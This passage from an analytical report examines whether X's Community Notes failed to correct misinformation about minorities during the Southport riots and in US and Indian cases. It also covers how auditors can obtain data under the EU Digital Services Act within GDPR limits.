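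Ball (2025), in *the Southport riots and Twitter's failure*, reported that notes appeared on fewer than 5% of the posts and took an average of 19 hours to appear on the first day of rioting. Misinformation posts whose notes stayed hidden drew 86 million views. Naema Malik, a Demos researcher, reported in *From Southport to Epping, social media's failure to act* that more than one post in five directly threatened racialised groups. More than half of the harmful posts targeted migrants, and 36% focused on Muslims.

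The accounts don't fully agree. Ball gives 92.7 million views for posts that explicitly threatened minorities, and Malik gives more than 67 million for what may be a smaller selection. Ball also calculates the publication rate as a share of posts, whereas Malik says that X published under 5% of the proposed *notes*, and Full Fact's *One year on, has the Government learned the lessons* (2025) likewise gives 4.6% of notes. The two rates could differ greatly. If 100 posts had three proposed notes each, and X published one note on each of 12 posts, 12% of the posts would have a published note, but X would have published only 4% of the notes.

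On either count, the case shows a failure. Volunteers had written corrections to false claims about a minority, but most readers never saw them while people from that minority were under attack. The case doesn't show that more notes would have prevented any violence, since some rioters may never have looked at X or believed a correction.

#### How unusual was it?

A single event can't show how often such failures occur, particularly when researchers chose it because it went badly. A study that the Board cites found that 8.3% of all notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025 were published, so 4.6% is a little over half the long-run rate. But notes on almost any divisive subject, including elections, are published at a below-average rate.

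Other crises make a better comparison. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, examined two in the United States as part of *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), its review of a year of X's data. ISD took 50 widely seen posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, and 50 with false claims about who had tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. It also gives the share of the remaining posts with proposed notes that stayed hidden, so a rate like Ball's can be estimated.

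| Event | Visible note, all posts sampled | Visible note, posts with a proposed note |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | 10% | About 18% |
| Assassination attempt | Just over 20% | Roughly two thirds |
| British riots | Not known | Under 5% |

The riots have the worst results, as one would expect if notes served minorities poorly. The hurricane rumours mainly stirred up hostility towards relief agencies, not a minority. But the American samples contained only heavily viewed posts, which tend to attract more raters, and the last column is based on only about 27 posts for the hurricanes and 17 for the assassination attempt. The British figure also depends on Ball's reading that Demos counted posts, not notes. For a fair comparison, an auditor would have to match posts on views, country and number of ratings, then check whether the gap remained.

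Starting from proposed notes also leaves out posts that nobody tried to correct. The Board cites an analysis of five prominent accounts that pushed false information about Southport. The accounts shared 1,060 posts at the height of the riots, and one received a note. Many of the others may not have needed one, so the share of posts that needed a note but never got one is unknown.

#### Did the bridging rule cause it?

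Demos blamed the design. According to Ball, it argued that a system that waits for people with different politics to agree is almost bound to be inadequate in such a polarised crisis. This is plausible, but several other causes would produce the same hidden notes:

- Too few people had rated the note when it mattered.
- Raters from both camps found it unclear or badly sourced.
- Followers of a popular account voted it down. De la Fuente and colleagues describe an influencer with more than 100,000 followers who called for votes against a note on a hurricane conspiracy theory. Within an hour the note received a surge of "Not Helpful" ratings, and it later disappeared.

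An auditor with an archived copy of the ratings could separate these causes. In a hypothetical example, members of the affected communities judge 100 of the hidden notes to be accurate and protective. Forty have fewer than ten ratings, so no version of the rule would have published them. Another 35 have strong approval in one camp and little in the other, and X would have published them if it required only an overall majority. The last 25 have middling ratings in both camps. Bridging would account for 35 of the 100 failures, and recruiting more raters might help more than changing the formula.

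Even those 35 notes wouldn't show that a missing axis was to blame. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, immigration divides raters on the main left–right axis more than any other topic they examined. If the camps split over notes about migrants, the model captured that disagreement and withheld the notes because of it. Muslims and migrants were affected by the riots, but they may not have been outside the main divide on this subject. The case therefore gives little support to the claim that bridging overlooks disagreement beyond left and right, though this didn't make the people affected any better protected.

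ISD also found other evidence of the same problem. Its analysts reviewed the 25 US election-related notes with the most votes and judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards. X had published two. The sample is tiny, and the notes with the most votes are likely to be the most disputed, so these figures can't be generalized to all election notes.

De la Fuente and colleagues also report that posts about the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants, were less likely to receive a note than posts about a flat Earth or faked moon landings. The harm here would fall on minorities, but political division is again an obvious explanation for the difference. Their topic map covers only notes that X published, so it can't show how many accurate notes about the theory were never published.

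### Reports from India

The Board's argument should be easiest to test in India, because religion and caste matter there alongside party. The available reports are suggestive but lack detail.

The Trusted Information Alliance's *Community Notes as One Layer in a Multi-Stack Moderation System* (2025), a submission to the Board from India, cites a post that it says targeted "a demographic", without naming the group. A contributor proposed a note linking to a fact-check that debunked the post, but the note remained unpublished. The Alliance attributes this to a lack of ratings from people of different ideologies. It doesn't give the ratings, so readers can't tell whether the two sides disagreed or hardly anyone rated the note. The Alliance was also arguing for professional fact-checking, which gave it a reason to choose examples of failure.

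The journalists Deep and Krishan reported that Community Notes failed to challenge a prominent claim during India's 2024 general election. Prime Minister Narendra Modi and his party had said that the opposition's manifesto promised to divert resources from disadvantaged castes to Muslims, which news organisations and fact-checkers disputed. X had opened the programme to Indian contributors only that April, so inexperience and a shortage of raters could explain the failure as well as the bridging rule could.

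The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *X's Community Notes and the South Asian Misinformation Crisis* (2025) provides some evidence in the system's favour. It describes two proposed notes that X did not publish, one containing personal insults and one containing blanket abuse of public institutions. The bridging test stopped one, and the other failed because too few raters found it helpful. Bridging can evidently block abuse that appeals to one side, as its designers intended. Neither case tests the Board's concern about abuse that appeals to both sides.

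None of these reports, from Britain, America or India, documents a harmful note that X published because hostile majorities agreed on it. They all describe missing corrections or abuse that the system caught. To document the Board's scenario, an auditor would need a published note, ratings showing approval on both sides of the axis, and a judgment from members of the minority that the note harmed them. X's public files contain the first two. Perhaps nobody has published such a case because it is rare, but few people have looked for one, and the Board's unnamed consortium may already have one.

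### What data an outside auditor can obtain

X is much easier to audit than Meta or TikTok because it publishes its scoring code and data. De la Fuente and colleagues found that by late 2025 neither Meta nor TikTok had published its algorithm or given the public access to notes and ratings. Outsiders therefore can't re-run Meta's scoring or check how many contributors it has.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives auditors some rights that don't depend on a company's goodwill. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, Facebook and Instagram.

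| Source | Who can use it | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Published risk assessments and audit reports | Anyone | The company's account of its risks and an independent firm's check, with confidential parts removed |
| Publicly accessible data (Article 40(12)) | Qualifying researchers, including those at non-profit bodies | Public posts and related figures, where technically possible in real time |
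| Non-public data (Article 40(4)) | Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted | Internal data needed to study systemic risks in the EU |

#### Risk assessments and independent audits

Under Article 34, these platforms must assess their systemic risks at least once a year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider effects on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, and on public debate and security. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds including religion, language and disability. It doesn't mention caste or gender identity, but its list of grounds is open-ended and includes sex, birth and social origin.

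If Meta replaced fact-checking with notes in Europe, it would struggle to argue that the change was too minor to assess. But the law doesn't prescribe a method for the assessment, so a platform could discuss discrimination in general terms without reporting how many harmful notes it had shown about Roma people, for example.

Article 37 requires the platform to pay for a yearly audit by an independent organisation and to give the auditors access to its data and premises. The auditors check whether the platform has met its legal duties. They may conclude that it assessed discrimination properly without themselves computing error rates for each affected group. The reports still help outside researchers by showing which risks the platform considered and which it left out.

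#### Researcher access

Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. They apply to a national regulator, and the Irish regulator makes the final decision for X and Meta because both have their European headquarters in Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that the request is necessary and proportionate. The company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

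The most useful data to request for an audit of notes might be the number of people who saw each post before and after its note appeared, or the posts that users have since deleted. A researcher could then work out how many readers saw a false claim about a minority without the correction, which isn't possible with the public files.

The research must concern systemic risks in the EU. That covers X's notes about Muslims in France, for example, but wouldn't normally cover notes about caste in India or the riots in Britain, which has left the EU. The requirement also limits such research on Meta's notes while they operate only in the United States.

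Enforcement has been slow, so anyone planning an audit should allow for a long wait. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access.

### Limits on collecting sensitive data

Access to a platform's data doesn't give an auditor the right to record which users are Muslim or disabled. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data about health or sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this covers information from which somebody could deduce such a trait, so guessing users' religion from their surnames doesn't avoid the prohibition.

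Two exceptions matter most here. The first is explicit consent, which suits a targeted panel. The second is scientific research, which can qualify without consent, but only where EU or national law provides for it and the researchers use suitable safeguards, so its availability varies between countries.

Labelling notes instead of people avoids most of these difficulties. A note may still contain sensitive details about a named person, which the auditor should remove before sharing the file.

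Volunteers' rating histories need more protection than ordinary survey answers. X identifies its contributors by codes, and anyone can download all the ratings attached to a code. If a member of the congregation told an auditor which code was hers and that record leaked, readers could look up every rating in her public history, including those on notes about her own prayer hall. The auditor can reduce this risk by calculating the results on the volunteer's own device, or by deleting the code as soon as the calculation is finished. It also helps to publish results only for groups large enough that no member's ratings are recognisable.
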